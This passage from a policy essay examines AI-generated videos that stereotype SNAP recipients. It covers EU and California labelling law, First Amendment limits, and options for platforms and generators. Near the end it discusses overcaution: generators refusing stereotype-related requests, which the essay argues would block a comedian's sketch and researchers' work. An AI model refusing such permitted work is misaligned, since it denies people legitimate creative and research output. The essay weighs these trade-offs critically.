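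People who regularly earn money from posting generated videos count as professionals and must label them, but people who post them in a personal capacity don't have to. If two accounts posted identical SNAP clips, only the account that regularly earns money from them would have to label its clip. This makes some sense as a way to spare ordinary users from regulation, but a viewer is equally likely to be fooled by either clip.

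Makers of satire must also disclose the use of AI, but they can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission's guidelines limit this exception to videos whose satire is evident to viewers, and require the ordinary label when a video is also informative. The Atlanta clip imitates local news, and most of the commenters whom the Times studied seem to have believed it, so its maker would struggle to argue that the satire is evident. The maker of the July clip has a stronger case, because the guidelines treat exaggeration as a sign of satire and nearly everything in that clip is exaggerated. The July clip could therefore carry a more discreet label than the Atlanta clip, even though its caricature is cruder.

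Even so, Article 50 might have made little difference to the Atlanta clip. The person who first posted it had labelled it. The people who copied it had not used an AI system, so the labelling duty does not appear to cover them, and the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve the marks that AI generators add. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate, and lists prominent markings on deceptive video as one of the measures they can use.

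### California's hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act also came into operation on 2 August 2026. At first it applied to companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these companies had to embed a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio clip their systems made, let users add a visible one, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system had made something.

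Within two months, the state amended the law through SB 1000, which was enacted on 30 September with immediate effect. The amendment removed the million-user threshold and the duty to offer a visible label. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the hidden disclosure must now include the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must be extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

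Californians who scroll past a new SNAP clip may therefore see no warning. Before the amendment passed, the law's author, State Senator Josh Becker, acknowledged in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that "most people won't notice dramatic changes overnight." The hidden record is more useful to journalists, researchers and platforms than to viewers.

California's approach to copied videos is better than Europe's. From 1 January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* requires large platforms to let users inspect the record of how a video was made. It also bars them from knowingly stripping that record from uploads where keeping it is technically feasible. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announces a new ban on deleting digital watermarks. If these rules work, a labelled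 clip copied from TikTok to another platform would lose its caption but keep the evidence of its origin. Heavy compression could still accidentally destroy that evidence.

State authorities can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that left out one disclosure for 30 days could face $150,000 in penalties. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, so a SNAP recipient who thinks a clip has harmed her would have to persuade the attorney general or another authority to act.

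She would find little help elsewhere in US law. Most state deepfake laws protect election candidates or identifiable people, especially those shown in sexual images without their consent. The governor's announcement includes updated California laws on likeness and impersonation, but these also apply only when someone has taken a real person's image or identity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) gives pornography, scams and political disinformation as examples of harms from synthetic content. Federal rules are at an early stage, and in late September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump to endorse an approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

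### What the First Amendment allows

Courts would almost certainly strike down an outright ban on the SNAP clips, because the First Amendment protects a great deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses all protection because it is false. Governments can punish falsehoods that cause particular kinds of harm, such as fraud or defamation. But defamation generally requires an identifiable victim, and the tens of millions of SNAP recipients are too large a group for any one of them to sue.

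The Supreme Court once upheld a conviction for defaming a racial group, in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), after a man distributed leaflets attacking Black people in Chicago. It has never formally overruled that decision, but few lawyers would rely on it now. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down a local ban on symbols that aroused anger on the basis of race, and in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) it held that the government could not refuse to register a trademark for disparaging a racial group.

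US law strongly protects satire, even when it is cruel to a real person. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for a magazine that had published a lewd parody of a well-known preacher, which readers could not reasonably have taken as fact. A clip that mocks an invented woman damages no real person's reputation. Its maker would not need to show that viewers recognized it as satire, since a false story about no one in particular is already hard to punish.

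A dispute over election videos shows how courts may treat laws about AI. In 2024 California banned some deceptive videos about candidates and required a label on parodies. The law was challenged by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October, partly because the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video, and struck it down in August 2025. The same judge rejected a companion law that made large platforms block or label such videos, based on Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. California had a stronger reason to act in those cases than it would have with the SNAP clips, because there was a real candidate and an election to protect.

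Rules that require labels on AI-generated content have a better chance in court. Courts give governments more room to make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, although in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court limited this to information that is factual and uncontroversial. The label "An AI system made this video" probably qualifies, but "This video repeats a racist stereotype" surely would not, so the government couldn't require it. If Mendelberg's theory of priming is right, though, the second label is the one that could reduce the influence of racial resentment.

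A government order to recommend the clips less often would also be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that platforms exercise their own free-speech rights when they apply their standards to decide what appears in their main feeds. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, as some recommendation systems may.

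These limits apply to governments. OpenAI, TikTok and Fox News can all refuse to make, recommend or publish a clip for almost any reason, and a platform could add the warning about stereotypes voluntarily.

### Choosing between the responses

| Response | Likely effect | Risk of mistakes | Cost to legitimate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators refuse requests | Prevents some clips entirely, but users can reword or switch tools | High, because intent is hard to judge | High |
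| Visible AI labels | Fewer people fooled, perhaps little change in views on SNAP | Low with a generator's own mark, high with detection software alone | Low when correct |
| Fewer recommendations | Possibly a much smaller audience | Moderate, but easy to reverse | Moderate |
| No payment | Fewer clips from people who make them for money | Moderate | Lost income, though people can still post |
| Newsroom checks | No endorsement from a trusted outlet | Low | Very low |

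Refusing to generate videos that use the stereotype is probably the worst general rule, though it is the most tempting. A Black comedian might want a sketch about a loud woman at a benefits office, in which the joke is on the clerk or on viewers who expected the woman to be a cheat. The comedian's request may look almost the same as one from somebody who wants to humiliate welfare recipients. A company could try to distinguish them by asking about the user's race, but that would be intrusive, users could easily lie, and the answer wouldn't show whether the video is contemptuous. Refusing both requests would take a tool away from the people with the most reason to make fun of the stereotype. It would also block researchers who wanted to generate clips for the missing experiment on welfare attitudes.

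The case for restraint is stronger still because nobody has shown that the clips lowered support for SNAP. A policy that restricts a lot of lawful speech to protect public opinion on welfare should rest on better evidence that such videos change it. A video can humiliate recipients even if it changes no votes, and a company may still decide not to make such videos for anyone.

Someone would also have to apply any rule against welfare stereotypes to powerful people. The agriculture secretary's "SNAP FRAUDSTER" post used a photograph that appears to show a man police had actually arrested. Removing the post would mean deleting a true story from the official who runs the programme, but leaving it up would mean enforcing the rule only against people with less power. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill would have an obvious reason to leave it up.

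Newsroom checks should come first, since they cost little and would have prevented the most damaging mistake in this case. The next best option is to withhold payment from unlabelled realistic videos, which targets the financial motive for making them rather than the opinions they express. A satirist who adds a label keeps the audience and the income. Labels are worth having because people deserve to know whether a witness in a video is real, even if the label doesn't change what they think about food stamps. To inform viewers, it matters more that platforms keep a video's AI mark on every copy and display it than that users remember to add a label.

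Platforms can reasonably pause recommendations of a clip that is spreading fast, looks like news or testimony, and has no known source. They should give the person who posted it a quick way to appeal, because a real welfare recipient's angry video about losing her benefits could easily meet all three conditions.

Generators could still refuse some narrower requests without judging anyone's racial views. The Atlanta clip used the identity of a real television station to make an invented confession look like reporting. A rule against realistic fake interviews under a real news outlet's name would have blocked it regardless of the woman's race or what she said about food stamps. The rule would also block some parodies of television news, but the comedian could still make her sketch.
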